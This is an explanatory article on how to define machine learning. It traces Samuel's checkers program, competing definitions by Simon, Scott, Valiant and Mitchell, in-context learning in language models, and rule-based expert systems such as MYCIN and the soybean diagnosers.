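# What counts as machine learning: hand-written rules, heuristic search and simple statistical classifiers

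## One checkers program with rules, search and learning in it

Machine learning is the part of artificial intelligence (AI) in which a program gets some of its behaviour from data or experience, rather than having a person write all of it. Most people would agree that a program has learned something if it works out how to recognise spam from thousands of e-mails that people have sorted. They disagree about a benefits program that applies hand-written rules, a chess program that plays well by trying millions of continuations, and an old statistical formula whose few numbers a bank has fitted to past loans. Researchers have proposed competing definitions of learning that do not all draw the line in the same place.

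Arthur Samuel's checkers (draughts) program from the 1950s combined hand-written rules, search and learning. *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (Samuel, 1959) describes all three in detail and reports on the program's play on an IBM 704 computer. Samuel worked at IBM and built the program largely in his spare time. IBM showed it on television in February 1956, and the encyclopedia entry *Samuel's Checkers Player* calls it the first machine learning system to receive public recognition. It was not the first work of its kind, and *Irreducible worlds of inexhaustible meaning*, by the historian Aaron Mendon-Plasek (2023), covers machine learning research from the early 1950s.

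### The rules and the list of features

In checkers, each side starts with twelve men, which move diagonally forward, capture by jumping and become kings when they reach the far side. A player who cannot move loses. Samuel wrote these rules into the program as instructions for finding every legal move from a given position and rejecting illegal moves by the opponent, and playing games did not change these instructions. A rule in this sense is an instruction that a person wrote in advance, and a program that decides by following such instructions is a rule-based system.

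To help the program choose a good move from the legal ones, Samuel drew up a list of features, or properties of a position that the program could count. The most important was piece advantage, the difference between the two sides' material, with a king counted as 3 and a man as 2. Others measured mobility (how many squares a side could move to), control of the eight central squares, or whether a side still guarded its back row. The final list had 38 features besides piece advantage. Some came from the vocabulary of checkers experts, though Samuel left out concepts that experts seemed to use but that he could not define. He found a few others more or less by accident.

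### Looking ahead

In principle, a computer could play checkers perfectly by following every possible game to its end. Samuel put the number of move choices at around 10<sup>40</sup>, which would take 10<sup>21</sup> centuries to examine at three per billionth of a second. His program therefore looked only a few moves ahead and estimated how good the resulting positions were. This is heuristic search, which means trying many possibilities to find a solution and using a rule of thumb (a heuristic) to judge which look promising.

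The estimate came from an evaluation function, a formula that scores a position. Samuel's formula multiplied each feature by a number called its weight and added up the results. A large weight makes a feature count for a lot, and a negative weight makes it count against the side that has it.

A small case with invented numbers shows how the formula and the search work together. Suppose there are only three features, each measured as the program's side minus the opponent's, and the formula is

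score = (10 × piece advantage) + (2 × mobility) + (2 × centre control).

In the current position the material is level, and the program is 3 ahead on mobility and 1 behind in the centre. The score is 0 + 6 − 2 = +4, which looks slightly favourable. The program has two legal moves, A and B, and the opponent has two replies to each.

| Program's move | Opponent's reply | Piece advantage | Mobility | Centre control | Score |
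|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | first | +1 | +1 | 0 | +12 |
| A | second | −1 | +2 | −1 | −8 |
| B | first | 0 | +1 | −2 | −2 |
| B | second | 0 | +2 | 0 | +4 |

Move A can lead to the highest score, +12, but only if the opponent plays badly. Minimax assumes that the opponent will always pick the reply that is worst for the program, so move A is worth −8 and move B is worth −2. The program chooses B, the higher of the two, and assigns −2 to the current position as its "backed-up" score. A deeper search repeats this step at every level, taking the minimum on the opponent's turns and the maximum on the program's own.

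Samuel used rules of thumb to set how many plies, or moves by one side, the program looked ahead. It usually looked at least three plies ahead, and further when a capture was pending, because a score taken in the middle of an exchange of pieces means little. It never looked past twenty plies, because by then it had run out of memory for look-ahead moves. A move usually took about thirty seconds.

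### Learning by storing, and learning by changing the weights

So far nothing in the program has learned. Samuel added two procedures, and tested them separately.

In what Samuel called rote learning, the program saved positions from its games together with their backed-up scores. If a three-ply search ends at a stored position whose score came from its own three-ply search, the program gets the benefit of six plies. It saves the new score too, and later games can build on that. Samuel had to add a small penalty for each ply of delay, because without it the program could reach a won position and then wander among winning moves without finishing the game. He also built in forgetting, so that a stored position aged at regular intervals, became younger each time the program used it, and was deleted at a certain age. By 1959 the tape held about 53,000 positions. The program had learned to open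 well and to recognise most won and lost endings far in advance, but its middle game had hardly improved, and Samuel estimated that improving it would take at least twenty times as many positions.

Samuel chose the evaluation function by hand and kept it fixed during the rote-learning tests. He tried several sets of features and weights on published games, measured how well the resulting scores agreed with the masters' moves, and kept the best set, which had four features.

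Learning by generalization, his name for the other procedure, left this choice largely to the program. Its principle was that a score which takes look-ahead into account is more trustworthy than a score without it. In the invented position above, the formula gave +4 and the search gave −2, so the formula was too optimistic by 6. Mobility had pushed the score up and centre control had pulled it down, so mobility deserves less weight and centre control more. If the weights change from 2 and 2 to 1 and 3, the formula gives the same position 0 + 3 − 3 = 0, which is closer to what the search found. Repeated over many positions, such corrections make the formula's quick estimate resemble the result of a deeper search. (Samuel's program spread the comparison over a slightly longer stretch of play: it set the score saved at its previous move against the backed-up score at the current one.)

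The program adjusted its weights indirectly. For each feature it kept a running figure between −1 and +1 for how well the sign of the feature's contribution had matched the sign of the error. After a match the figure moved towards +1 by 1/*N* of the remaining distance, and after a mismatch it moved towards −1 in the same way. *N* started at 16, to keep early experience from swinging the figures too far, and rose with play to at most 256, so that later experience still counted. The program then turned the figures into weights that were powers of two. After 42 games the largest figure, 0.45, gave a weight of 2<sup>18</sup>, and a figure of 0.40 gave 2<sup>16</sup>. Only 16 of the 38 features were in use at any time. A feature that repeatedly had the weakest figure went to the back of a reserve list, and the feature at the front of the list replaced it.

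The program practiced by playing against itself as two players, which Samuel named Alpha and Beta. Alpha changed its weights during the game and Beta did not. When Alpha won, Beta took over Alpha's formula. Usually after three losses, the program set Alpha's leading weight to zero to move it off what was assumed to be the wrong track.

Adjusting the weights is now called training, the process of setting a model's parameters or structure from data. A parameter is a number in the model that is set from data rather than by hand. Samuel, however, called the features "parameters" and the weights "coefficients". In a 1962 essay quoted in Strick van Linschoten's *Arthur Samuel and the ‘Frontier of Automation’* (2021), he described the general method, which requires an automatic test of how well the current weights perform and a mechanism that alters them to improve performance.

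A weighted sum of features, which Samuel's program used to score checkers positions, can also sort e-mail. If the features describe a message, such as the number of links in it, and every message above a certain score is treated as spam, the weighted sum becomes a classifier, a program that assigns an input to one of several classes. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) use a spam filter to explain learning from labelled examples. People mark e-mails as "spam" or "not spam", and the system learns which patterns go with which label. Samuel's program had no such labels for its positions and used its own deeper search as a substitute.

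Statistical learning fits a function to data and judges it by its errors on new data. Symbolic AI builds intelligent programs from explicit symbols, facts, rules and search. Samuel's program has a good deal of both, and he did not present them as rivals. In 1959 he contrasted two ways of getting a machine to learn. One was to start with a randomly connected network and shape it by reward and punishment. The other was to design a highly organised system that could learn only certain things. He chose the organised system because he considered it much more efficient, although it had to be reprogrammed for every new task.

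### What the program achieved, and what Samuel supplied

Samuel reported that after 8 or 10 hours of machine play, a computer could learn to play better checkers than the person who wrote its program. Progress was uneven, however. In a first series of 28 games with changing weights, Alpha won 16 and lost 12 against Beta. It played extremely poorly at the start, and good amateurs who tried it midway through found it "tricky but beatable". The top-ranked features kept changing places. Samuel then made the corrections more cautious, partly because bad moves by the opponent had been misleading the program, and in the first 28 games of a new series Alpha won 18, lost 4 and drew 6. Because Alpha was playing a copy of itself, these results show improvement and stability more than absolute strength. After 28 games the program still could not win a standard ending with two kings against one.

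The program's reputation soon exceeded its playing strength. According to the encyclopedia entry on it, the program beat one of America's best players in one game. This was the 1962 win over Robert Nealey, whom IBM had advertised as one of the nation's foremost players. Jonathan Schaeffer, whose book on computer checkers is quoted at length in the University of Alberta's *Arthur Samuel's Legacy*, found that Nealey's tournament record never justified that description and that Nealey lost from a drawn position through an elementary mistake. In 1966 the program lost all eight of its games against the two contenders for the world championship. In 1967 Samuel wrote in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II* that a much improved version still could not outplay masters. These results don't contradict the original claim, which was about beating the programmer.

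Samuel, however, supplied the rules, the features, the look-ahead with its stopping conditions, and the procedure for changing the weights, including every threshold in it. He also fixed the piece-advantage term, so the program could not alter it. He noted that if the sign of that term were reversed, the program would learn to play better and better "give-away" checkers, in which the aim is to lose one's pieces. The fixed term also ruled out a worthless solution, a formula that merely counted the squares on the board and so agreed perfectly with its own look-ahead. The program had to learn the weights of the other features, including whether each should count for or against a side. In the second series, 13 or 14 games of learning showed that many of the starting signs were wrong.

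People could draw opposite conclusions from this division of labour. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, the mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960) contrasted machines that play by a rigid evaluation with machines that revise their weights from past games. He argued that the second kind "escape from the completely effective control" of their maker, even if the list of factors they work with is rigid. Samuel answered in the same journal that September. In the excerpt on Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he insists that "nothing comes out which has not been put in", and that any intentions a machine seems to have are the programmer's own or follow from them by rules the programmer wrote. Samuel's argument is strong for the program's goal, which he had fixed himself. But he had not chosen the weights and could not have listed them before the games were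 played, which supports a good part of Wiener's point.

The part they were arguing about was a small share of the code. Samuel counted roughly 6,800 instructions in the program, of which 650 adjusted weights and 1,500 handled rote learning. Without either, the program still played what he called "a fairly interesting game". Does "machine learning" name the 650 instructions, the formula whose weights they set, or the whole program? And what should we call a program that has only the rules, the features and the look-ahead?

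European law has to decide what counts as AI, because the AI Act applies only to systems that meet its definition. The European Commission says that a chess program using minimax and a heuristic evaluation function may fall outside that definition. The classification also matters for safety. If a supplier says a system can be trusted because "there is no machine learning in it", the value of that assurance depends on which parts the supplier counted as learning and whether the other parts are any easier to check.

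## Definitions of learning and the cases that break them

Samuel put "machine learning" in the title of his 1959 paper but did not define it. He wrote only that the computer would behave in a way that, in people or animals, "would be described as involving the process of learning". That leaves the decision to ordinary usage, which is unclear about a program that merely stores board positions or one that has stopped changing. Later writers tried to be more exact, but their definitions disagree about quite simple cases, and most of them include something that few people would call learning.

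### "Without being explicitly programmed"

Many people credit Samuel with defining machine learning as the field that "gives computers the ability to learn without being explicitly programmed". The sentence does not appear in his 1959 paper, and the biographical page *Arthur Lee Samuel* describes it as a paraphrase that everyone cites. In the closest passage, Samuel complained that people had to specify methods of solution in minute detail. He expected that programming computers to learn from experience would eventually remove the need for much of this effort, but not all of it.

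The popular sentence can't serve as a definition by itself, because it uses the word "learn" to explain learning. The rest of it is the condition about programming, which is hard to apply even to Samuel's own program. In an unfinished paper, *Some Experiments in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1980), he recalled giving the program the rules and some expert knowledge of the game "as filtered through this programmer". He had also written the procedure that changed the weights. In *A.I. Where It Has Been and Where It Is Going* (1983), the draft of a talk, he wrote that computers would learn if people told them to and told them how.

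So Samuel thought of learning as something a person programs, with the games determining only the resulting weights. The popular sentence makes sense if it means that a person writes the procedure and data determine the result, but it leaves open how much of the result the data must determine.

### Doing better the second time

Herbert Simon, an economist and one of the founders of AI, defined learning in 1983 without mentioning programming. Paul Scott's *Learning* (1983) quotes his definition as "any change in a system that allows it to perform better the second time", whether on the same task or on another from the same population of tasks. Maclin's lecture notes *Machine Learning* quote a slightly different version, in which the changes are "adaptive" because they make the system more effective next time. The objections to Simon's definition apply to both versions.

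Scott, a computer scientist at the University of Michigan, reported that definitions of this kind were the most widely accepted in AI at the time. He called Simon's definition functional because it identifies learning by what it achieves and leaves open how it happens. This appeals to experimenters because they can measure performance before and after.

Scott's first counterexample is a razor. Someone who puts in a new blade will shave better the second time, but it would be odd to call changing the blade learning. Similarly, on a faster machine, Samuel's program could have looked further ahead in its thirty seconds and played better without using anything from its past games.

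The definition also excludes some cases of learning. Scott tells his readers that he was born on a Tuesday. They have certainly learned something, but it is hard to think of a task that anyone would perform better for knowing it. Scott considered the reply that useless facts should not count, and answered it with the example of a visitor to a strange town who happens to notice the public library. The knowledge is useless until a passer-by asks the way there. If usefulness decided the matter, whether the visitor had learned anything would depend on a question asked later.

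A defender of Simon could point to the word "allows" and argue that the visitor's knowledge allowed a better answer from the start, even if nobody ever asked. On this reading, the definition covers the library example, and perhaps the Tuesday example too, since someone might one day ask about Scott's birth. But almost any stored information would help with some imaginable task, so this reading loses the link to measured performance that made the definition attractive.

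Scott's harder case is Samuel's checkers program. According to Scott, when the program practiced against weak opponents, it learned to beat them but became worse at beating strong ones. All of these are games of checkers, drawn from the same population, so by Simon's test the program both learned and did not learn during the same period of practice.

The 1959 paper does not measure such a decline, but it describes a likely cause. Samuel reported that bad play by the opponent frequently fooled the program. The program compared scores from before and after the opponent's actual move. If that move was a blunder, the position looked better than the formula had predicted, and the program gave more weight to the features that had favoured it, although the improvement came from the opponent's mistake. Samuel's remedy was to correct only selected weights when a position turned out better than expected,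 and to continue correcting all the contributing weights when it turned out worse.

By 1967 Samuel had a more thorough remedy. He recorded about 250,000 positions from the published games of strong players and had the program adjust its formula towards the moves in those games, so that it followed good play from the start. He assumed that the published move was the only correct one, but admitted that it might not be.

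### Knowledge from experience

Scott's own definition leaves out performance. He held that a system learns when it makes "a retrievable representation of its past interactions with its environment", where "retrievable" means that the system itself can find and interpret the information. He also defined learning more briefly as "the organization of experience" and, in philosophical terms, as "any process through which a system acquires synthetic a posteriori knowledge". Synthetic knowledge concerns how the world happens to be, rather than what follows from logic or the meanings of words. A posteriori knowledge comes from experience. Scott contrasted it with what the designer supplies, including rules of inference and any facts about the world that the system has from the beginning.

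This handles Scott's own examples well. A razor with a new blade keeps no record, so it has not learned. The reader who now knows about the Tuesday has a record and can retrieve it, so the reader has learned. The checkers program that practised on weak players has learned too. Scott argued that its weighted formula was a model of the opponent's behaviour, on the assumption that the opponent uses minimax and tries to gain pieces. A program that has practised on weak players would then have a fair model of weak opponents. Samuel described the formula as an approximation to the program's own deeper search, so on his description the opponent affects it only through the moves actually played. Either way, it is more informative to say that the program learned something unhelpful than that it failed to learn.

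The definition is very broad, however. A program that logs every order a shop receives and can look them up would count as learning, because it has built a retrievable representation of its dealings with the world. Scott accepted some of this breadth, and counted truth maintenance systems, which keep a program's stored beliefs consistent with one another, as part of learning. He also refused to separate learning from reasoning, and pointed to Plato's *Meno*, where a slave boy arrives at a geometrical result by answering Socrates' questions. Other researchers, including Thomas Dietterich, have wanted to separate the two. Dietterich's test is whether the program could already have worked out the result.

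Scott's line between what a program gets from its designer and what it gets from experience is also harder to draw than it looks. If a designer types a library's opening hours into a program before selling it, the program was supplied with that knowledge. If a user types in the same hours a week later, the program has acquired them from its environment. The stored record is identical in both cases, so one can't tell whether the program learned without knowing its history.

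Simon had asked why anyone should make computers learn instead of programming the knowledge in, since human learning is slow and one program's knowledge can be copied to any number of others. Scott answered that somebody must first have the knowledge in a form that can be written down. Much expertise isn't in that form, and a grandmaster can't supply an algorithm that reproduces his play. Samuel had consulted some of the best checkers players in the world and found them "quite unable to express their immense knowledge of the game in words". Scott thought copying and learning complement each other, because copying spreads knowledge structures but only learning creates new ones.

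### Probably approximately correct

Valiant (1984), in *A Theory of the Learnable*, started from a definition close to the popular one. A program for a task has been learned if someone or something acquired it by "any means other than explicit programming". Because this excludes only explicit programming, a program produced by accident would qualify. Valiant treated being programmed and learning with no programming at all as two extremes, and regarded many of the accepted kinds of learning as mixtures of them.

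Valiant also saw that a teacher can use examples to pass instructions to the learner. A teacher who chooses the examples and their order can use two of them as the 0 and 1 of a binary code and spell out an entire program in what looks like data. Valiant's learner therefore receives typical cases of a concept at random, with their natural frequencies. It may also ask whether a particular case is an instance of the concept.

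Valiant also gave a positive test of success, using a single number, *h*, to set how demanding it is. A class of concepts is learnable if one procedure works for every concept in the class and every distribution of examples. With probability at least 1 − 1/*h*, the procedure must find a program that never accepts a wrong case and misses at most a fraction 1/*h* of the right ones, with common cases counting for more than rare ones. Its running time may grow only polynomially with *h*, the size of the program to be learned and the number of variables.

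Later writers usually replace *h* with two separate numbers, as Dietterich, in the review *Machine Learning* (1990), did. Let *f* be the true rule and *g* the rule that the learner produces. The error of *g* is the probability that *f* and *g* disagree about a randomly drawn case. The learner is probably approximately correct if

Pr[error(*g*) > ε] < δ.

Here ε is the largest error that still counts as approximately correct, and δ limits the chance that an unrepresentative sample leads the learner to a rule with a larger error. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the learner must have a better than 95% chance of finding a rule that is wrong in at most one case in ten.

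For a learner that picks a rule agreeing with all its examples, a short argument shows how many examples are enough. Take any rule with an error greater than ε. It agrees with one random example with probability less than 1 − ε, and with *m* independent examples with probability less than (1 − ε)<sup>*m*</sup>. Let *H* be the hypothesis space, the set of all rules that the learner can choose from, and |*H*| the number of rules in it. The chance that at least one bad rule survives all the examples is then at most |*H*|(1 − ε)<sup>*m*</sup>. This falls below δ if

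*m* ≥ (1/ε)(ln(1/δ) + ln |*H*|).

Suppose a spam filter uses ten yes-or-no features, such as whether a message contains a link. A rule can require each feature to be present, require it to be absent, or ignore it, which gives 3<sup>10</sup>, or 59,049, possible rules. With the values of ε and δ above, 140 labelled e-mails are enough. The guarantee holds only if at least one of these rules fits all the examples and future mail comes from the same distribution as the sample.

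Dietterich called this a major breakthrough because it made evidence part of the definition. A program that reaches a correct conclusion by luck, from too few examples to justify it, has not learned. But the criterion suits only some kinds of learning. Valiant restricted his theory to recognising whether a concept applies. Samuel's checkers program fits Valiant's general wording, but the criterion can't show that it learned. The program had a different task, and its own moves helped to determine which positions it saw, so its examples were not independent draws from a fixed distribution. Samuel warned that his experiments had not shown the procedure to be completely stable or certain to reach the best weights.

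Valiant also gave evidence that some functions can be programmed but not learned. Anyone who knows the key to a good cipher can write a short program that encodes messages with it. If a learner could recover even an approximation of that program from encoded examples, the cipher would be insecure. So if good ciphers exist, as cryptographers believe, some easily computed functions cannot be learned efficiently.

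### Experience, task and performance

The definition most often taught comes from Tom Mitchell's textbook *Machine Learning* (1997). A short version in Maclin's notes is "improving automatically with experience". In the full version, a program learns from experience *E* if *E* improves its performance at a class of tasks *T*, as measured by *P*. For Samuel's program, *T* might be playing checkers, *P* the share of games won, and *E* the games it played against itself.

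Having to name the task *T*, the performance measure *P* and the experience removes several of the earlier difficulties. A new razor blade is ruled out because it isn't experience. A program that has practised on weak players has learned with respect to games against weak players but not against strong ones, which is no contradiction. The Tuesday example counts as learning only for someone who names a task that uses it, such as answering questions about Scott. But whether a program has learned now depends on the choice of *T* and *P*, and different people can choose differently.

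Mitchell himself noted the odd consequence that a database that lets users update its entries fits his definition, because the experience of being updated improves its answers to queries. He accepted this because he wanted to mark out a class of programs that improve through experience, not to argue about whether the word "learning" would ordinarily cover all of them. Riddle (1999) repeats the example in course notes, alongside rote learning and caching, and compares the problem to defining intelligence.

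The idea was about twenty years old by then. *Models of Learning Systems* (1978), which Mitchell co-wrote, counts databases among the earliest systems that meet its definition of learning. It classifies learning systems by what they change. Databases change assertions, adaptive control systems change parameters, and concept-formation systems change structures.

Accepting the database does little harm in a textbook, and a stricter rule would have to settle how much of the work the program must do itself. But when a clerk corrects one customer's address, the database becomes right about that customer and no better about anyone else, whereas a spam filter gets better at messages that nobody has labelled. One could exclude the database by measuring *P* only on cases that were not part of *E*. Samuel's rote learning would still count, because a stored position also helps the program to judge other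 positions from which the search can reach it. The stricter version is clearly better for someone who wants to know whether a product contains machine learning, since an address book would pass Mitchell's definition.

### Learned systems and adaptive systems

These definitions mostly describe a process, but people who ask whether a program "is machine learning" are usually asking about a finished product. In Samuel's self-play games, a program could use learned weights without doing the learning itself. Alpha learned as it played, while Beta only took over Alpha's weights after a defeat. Samuel also temporarily switched off Alpha's learning to test it against published games.

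Alpha was an adaptive system, one that keeps changing its behaviour in response to data while in use. Beta was a learned system, one whose behaviour was shaped by data, whether or not it keeps changing. Most commercial classifiers resemble Beta. A developer trains the model, freezes its parameters and distributes copies, which don't change with use.

Under all five definitions, a frozen model learned during training, when a procedure set its parameters from data and its performance improved, but it does not learn in use, because nothing in it changes. Scott distinguished the parts of a system that build and maintain knowledge structures from the parts that use them. In these terms, the developer of a frozen model releases only the parts that use them.

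Such a product was therefore produced by learning but does not learn in use, and both facts matter to a buyer. A frozen model keeps computing the function that the developer tested, while an adaptive one may not, which is why regulators have special provisions for systems that change after release. But a frozen model can still become less accurate. If spammers change their style, the mail no longer comes from the distribution that the filter learned from, and the same rule makes more mistakes.

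### Examples in a prompt

A language model is a program trained on a large amount of text to predict what comes next. Its parameters are normally frozen when people use it, yet it can pick up new tasks from its prompt, the text a user gives it. If a prompt pairs "fig" with 3, "plum" with 4 and "cherry" with 6, and ends with "apple", a capable model will answer 5, the number of letters, although the prompt does not state the rule. Brown and colleagues (2020) called this in-context learning in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, the paper that introduced OpenAI's GPT-3. They gave the model no examples, one example or a few, without updating its parameters, and generally found that it did better with more examples.

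Mitchell's definition fits a language model that learns a task from examples in its prompt, with the examples as *E*. The popular definition fits too, because the data determined the result. Valiant's general wording fits if the prompt holds only examples. A prompt that states the rule in words is closer to programming, and examples chosen by a clever user fall somewhere between. Valiant avoided this problem by drawing examples at random. However, nobody has shown that a language model meets his guarantee for every task in some broad class.

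Whether a model learns from its prompt under Simon's definition depends on what "the system" includes. The model's parameters are the same the second time, so if the system is the model alone, nothing has changed. If the system includes the text in the prompt, it has changed, and it performs better until someone clears the text. Scott's definition leads to a similar result, because the prompt is a record of past interactions that the model can retrieve and interpret for as long as the record lasts.

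It is also unclear whether the examples in a prompt teach the model anything. Min and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, replaced the correct labels in prompts with random ones and found that accuracy on a range of classification tasks fell only slightly. The examples seemed to indicate which familiar task to do, and in what format. Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently*, reversed the labels, so that "positive" stood for negative. Small models largely kept to the usual meanings, while large ones were much better at following the reversed labels. It seems that a prompt can cue a task from training, and that a large enough model can also pick up a new rule from the prompt.

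In a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Richard Sutton argued that language models do not learn in the sense that matters. Sutton is a founder of reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from the consequences of its actions. *Arthur Lee Samuel* credits him with identifying Samuel's weight-changing method as the first use of one of the field's central techniques. In Sutton's view, language models learn to predict what a person would say, whereas an agent that learned from experience would predict what will happen and change when its prediction was wrong. It would learn continually, with no separate training phase.

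Patel replied that models do show some of this flexibility within a context. A model working on a mathematics problem may switch approaches when its first one is failing. But he did not think this was enough. In an essay three months earlier, he had argued that models are hard to use as employees because they do not get better over time as a person does. The two largely agreed about the frozen parameters but disagreed about how much an adjustment counts if it disappears when the conversation ends.

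Developers have two main ways to make such an adjustment last. They can let the model save notes to a file and read them again later. The model's parameters stay fixed but the product as a whole adapts, so whether this counts as learning depends on what one includes in the system. Developers can also change the parameters during use. In *Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025), Zweiger, Pari and colleagues trained a model to write its own training material from new information, then updated the parameters on that material. As the updates accumulated, the model did worse on earlier information. This problem, called catastrophic forgetting, is one reason developers usually prefer to freeze a model and test it before release.

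The table applies the definitions to the cases. In it, the popular sentence means that data determined the result. For Valiant, the table uses his general wording rather than his guarantee, whose conditions few of these cases meet.

| Case | Popular sentence | Simon | Scott | Valiant | Mitchell |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New razor blade, or a faster computer | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| A fact that no task needs (the Tuesday) | Unclear | No | Yes | No | Only if someone names a task |
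| Checkers program that practised on weak players | Yes | Against weak players only | Yes | Yes | Against weak players only |
| Database that users update | Yes | Yes | Yes | Doubtful, since users type in the answers | Yes |
| Training a model on data | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Using the model once its parameters are frozen | No | No | No | No | No |
| Frozen language model with examples in its prompt | Yes | Only while the examples remain | Only while the examples remain | Yes, if the prompt gives no instructions | Yes |

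## Hand-written rules

Most definitions of machine learning contrast learning with being told what to do, so they seem to exclude programs made only of hand-written rules. The best-known programs of this kind, the expert systems of the 1970s and 1980s, are harder to classify because their rules came from specialists with years of experience with real cases.

### How an expert system reaches a conclusion

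An expert system gives specialist advice in a narrow field. MYCIN, which Edward Shortliffe and colleagues developed at Stanford University in the 1970s, advised physicians on bacterial infections and which drugs to use against them. According to *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments*, an expert system has two main parts. The knowledge base holds facts and associations about the subject, which MYCIN stored mostly as if-then rules. The inference engine is the general machinery that applies the rules to a particular case.

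Shortliffe gives an English version of RULE037 in *Details of the Consultation System*. Under this rule, if an organism's identity is not certain and the organism is Gram-negative (as shown by a laboratory stain), rod-shaped and aerobic, there is "strongly suggestive evidence (.8)" that it belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae, a family that includes *E. coli*. The 0.8 is a certainty factor, a number from −1 to +1 that indicates how strongly the conditions support the conclusion.

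The engine links rules into chains. MYCIN mainly used backward chaining, which starts from a goal, such as identifying the organism. The engine finds the rules whose conclusions bear on that goal and treats each of their unknown conditions as a new goal. When it needs the organism's class, it tries RULE037, which requires the stain result, so it prompts the physician for it. If the engine cannot establish whether the organism is aerobic, it ignores the rule. Forward chaining starts from the known facts and derives what follows from them.

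A consultation does not change the rules. The knowledge base grew from 200 rules to almost 500 by 1978 because people kept adding to it.

### The expert's experience

The case against calling this learning is that people supplied the rules, which puts them on the designer's side of Scott's distinction between what a designer supplies and what a system gets from experience. The field used the word more loosely. Haas and Hendrix (1981), in *Machine Learning for Information Management*, described a program that would acquire facts from experts by talking to them in English, and called this "learning by being told". MYCIN's 1973 grant application proposed to let physicians "teach" the system their rules. But if typing in a rule counts as learning, so does typing an address into Mitchell's database, and the program still draws no conclusion that its users had not already drawn.

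A better argument for including MYCIN is that physicians learned its rules from experience. Stanley Cohen, a clinical pharmacologist, and Stanton Axline, an infectious disease specialist, had noticed patterns in the patients they treated, and Shortliffe wrote down what they knew. If a program had produced RULE037 from the same patients' records, everyone would say that the rule was learned. It seems arbitrary to say otherwise just because a person did the generalising. The argument assumes that the physicians got their rules from cases, that Shortliffe only copied them, and that a copy of something learned is itself learned.

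The rules came only partly from cases. RULE145 excludes five drugs, including erythromycin and vancomycin, for a patient with meningitis, and gives the conclusion the maximum certainty of 1. A physician would justify the rule by explaining that these drugs pass poorly from the blood into the fluid around the brain, which is knowledge of a mechanism rather than a count of patients. Clancey argued in *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System* that MYCIN's associations between data and hypotheses condense underlying disease models, and that only this deeper knowledge can support them. Physicians learn much of it from teachers and textbooks, so people had already taught some of MYCIN's knowledge to one another before it was put into a computer.

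MYCIN's rules took shape in conversation with two physicians, Cohen and Axline, so it is also misleading to say that the engineer copied them. The team first considered a network of linked facts, but found the knowledge of infectious disease too ill-structured for it. They chose rules partly because the physicians could follow and criticise a chain of them. Shortliffe kept a working prototype, so at each meeting the physicians could see the consequences of the rules they had stated. Some of the rules were probably much more explicit than anything the physicians had thought before.

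The remaining assumption is that a copy of something learned also counts as learned. This is sometimes true, since Samuel's Beta took over Alpha's weights and was a learned system as a result. But Beta's weights came from another program, not from a person. If human learning also carried over, a payroll program would be a learned system because accountants once learned the tax rules, and it would be hard to name any software that isn't. The cases differ in who performed the induction, which means drawing a general rule from particular examples that do not logically guarantee it. For MYCIN, people did. The argument is still right that such rules are limited by the experience behind them. Rules drawn from one hospital's patients can fail at another, just as a classifier trained on those patients can.

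### Experts against examples

In 1980, Michalski and Chilausky compared hand-written rules with rules induced by a program for diagnosing soybean diseases. Their motive, restated in a reprint (Michalski and Chilausky, 1999), was that drawing knowledge out of experts took so much time and effort. They wrote one set of rules from plant pathologists' descriptions of how they make a diagnosis. A program induced the other set from a few hundred cases that pathologists had already diagnosed. Mooney (1990), in *why various soybean databases*, noted that the 1980 paper covered 15 diseases and 35 features of the plant and its surroundings. The public data are split into 290 cases for training and 340 for testing (*Large Soybean Database*, 1988).

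Michalski, Davis and colleagues (1983), in *A Computer-Based Advisory System for Diagnosing Soybean Diseases in Illinois*, reported the results on 340 cases.

| Result on 340 cases | Rules from experts | Rules induced from examples |
|---|---|---|
| Correct disease ranked first | 71.8% | 97.6% |
| Correct disease ranked first or listed as an alternative | 96.9% | 100% |
| No diagnosis | 2.1% | 0% |
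| Average number of diagnoses offered | 2.90 | 2.64 |

The system scored every disease by how well its rule matched the plant, and listed those within 0.2 of the best score. The experts' rule for powdery mildew had three significant conditions (August or September, abnormal leaves, mildew on the upper leaf surface) and two confirmatory ones (low rainfall, and a temperature at or above normal). The team gave the significant conditions a combined weight of 0.8 and the confirmatory ones 0.2. A plant that met all the significant conditions and one of the confirmatory ones scored 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9. Downy mildew scored 0.79 on the same plant, so the system listed it as an alternative.

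Most of the gap between the rule sets therefore comes from ranking. The experts' rules nearly always listed the right disease but often did not rank it first. This also counts against the idea that the engineer copies what the expert knows. The pathologists' diagnoses were the standard of correctness, and the pathologists' own account of their reasoning reproduced those diagnoses less well than the rules a program drew from them.

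The size of the gap is open to some doubt, because the team that developed the induction program ran the experiment, on only one crop. The team also chose the scoring method and cut-off for each rule set by experiment, and if it did so on the test cases, both sets of figures are a little too favourable. In 1991 Marion Edwards tried some of the expert rules on the public copy of the data and could not reproduce the published results, but this is evidence against the copy more than against the experiment. In her notes, which Bloedorn forwarded to the archive in *Soybean data explanation* (1992), she traced part of the problem to 144 cases where the copy listed the stem as normal but also as fallen over, apparently because someone had swapped the codes for yes and no.

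Edwards also noticed that the two rule sets contradicted each other about a disease called phyllosticta leaf spot. The pathologists' rule required rainfall of at least normal, and the program's rule required at most normal. You can't tell from the wording of either condition which source it came from. The full rules did differ in style, because the team used a richer notation for the experts' rules, with weights and conditional clauses, while the induced rules were plain lists of alternatives. One alternative for purple seed stain was that the leaves are normal, the seeds are abnormal and the seed size is normal. A pathologist could have written that, so one has to ask where it came from to find out whether a program learned it.

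### Hand-written rules with fitted numbers

Many working systems combine hand-written rules with learning from examples. *Automated Knowledge-Base Refinement*, by Mooney, describes programs that start from an expert's rules and revise them to fit examples. One of them, EITHER, added and deleted rules and conditions, and raised the accuracy of expert rules for soybean diseases by 30 percentage points using 100 examples. Another, RAPTURE, kept the rules at first and adjusted their certainty factors with backpropagation, the standard method for training neural networks. Mooney's group ran it on a version of MYCIN's rule base. After such a run, RULE037 could have the same conditions as before, but its certainty factor, originally 0.8, would be a parameter fitted to examples.

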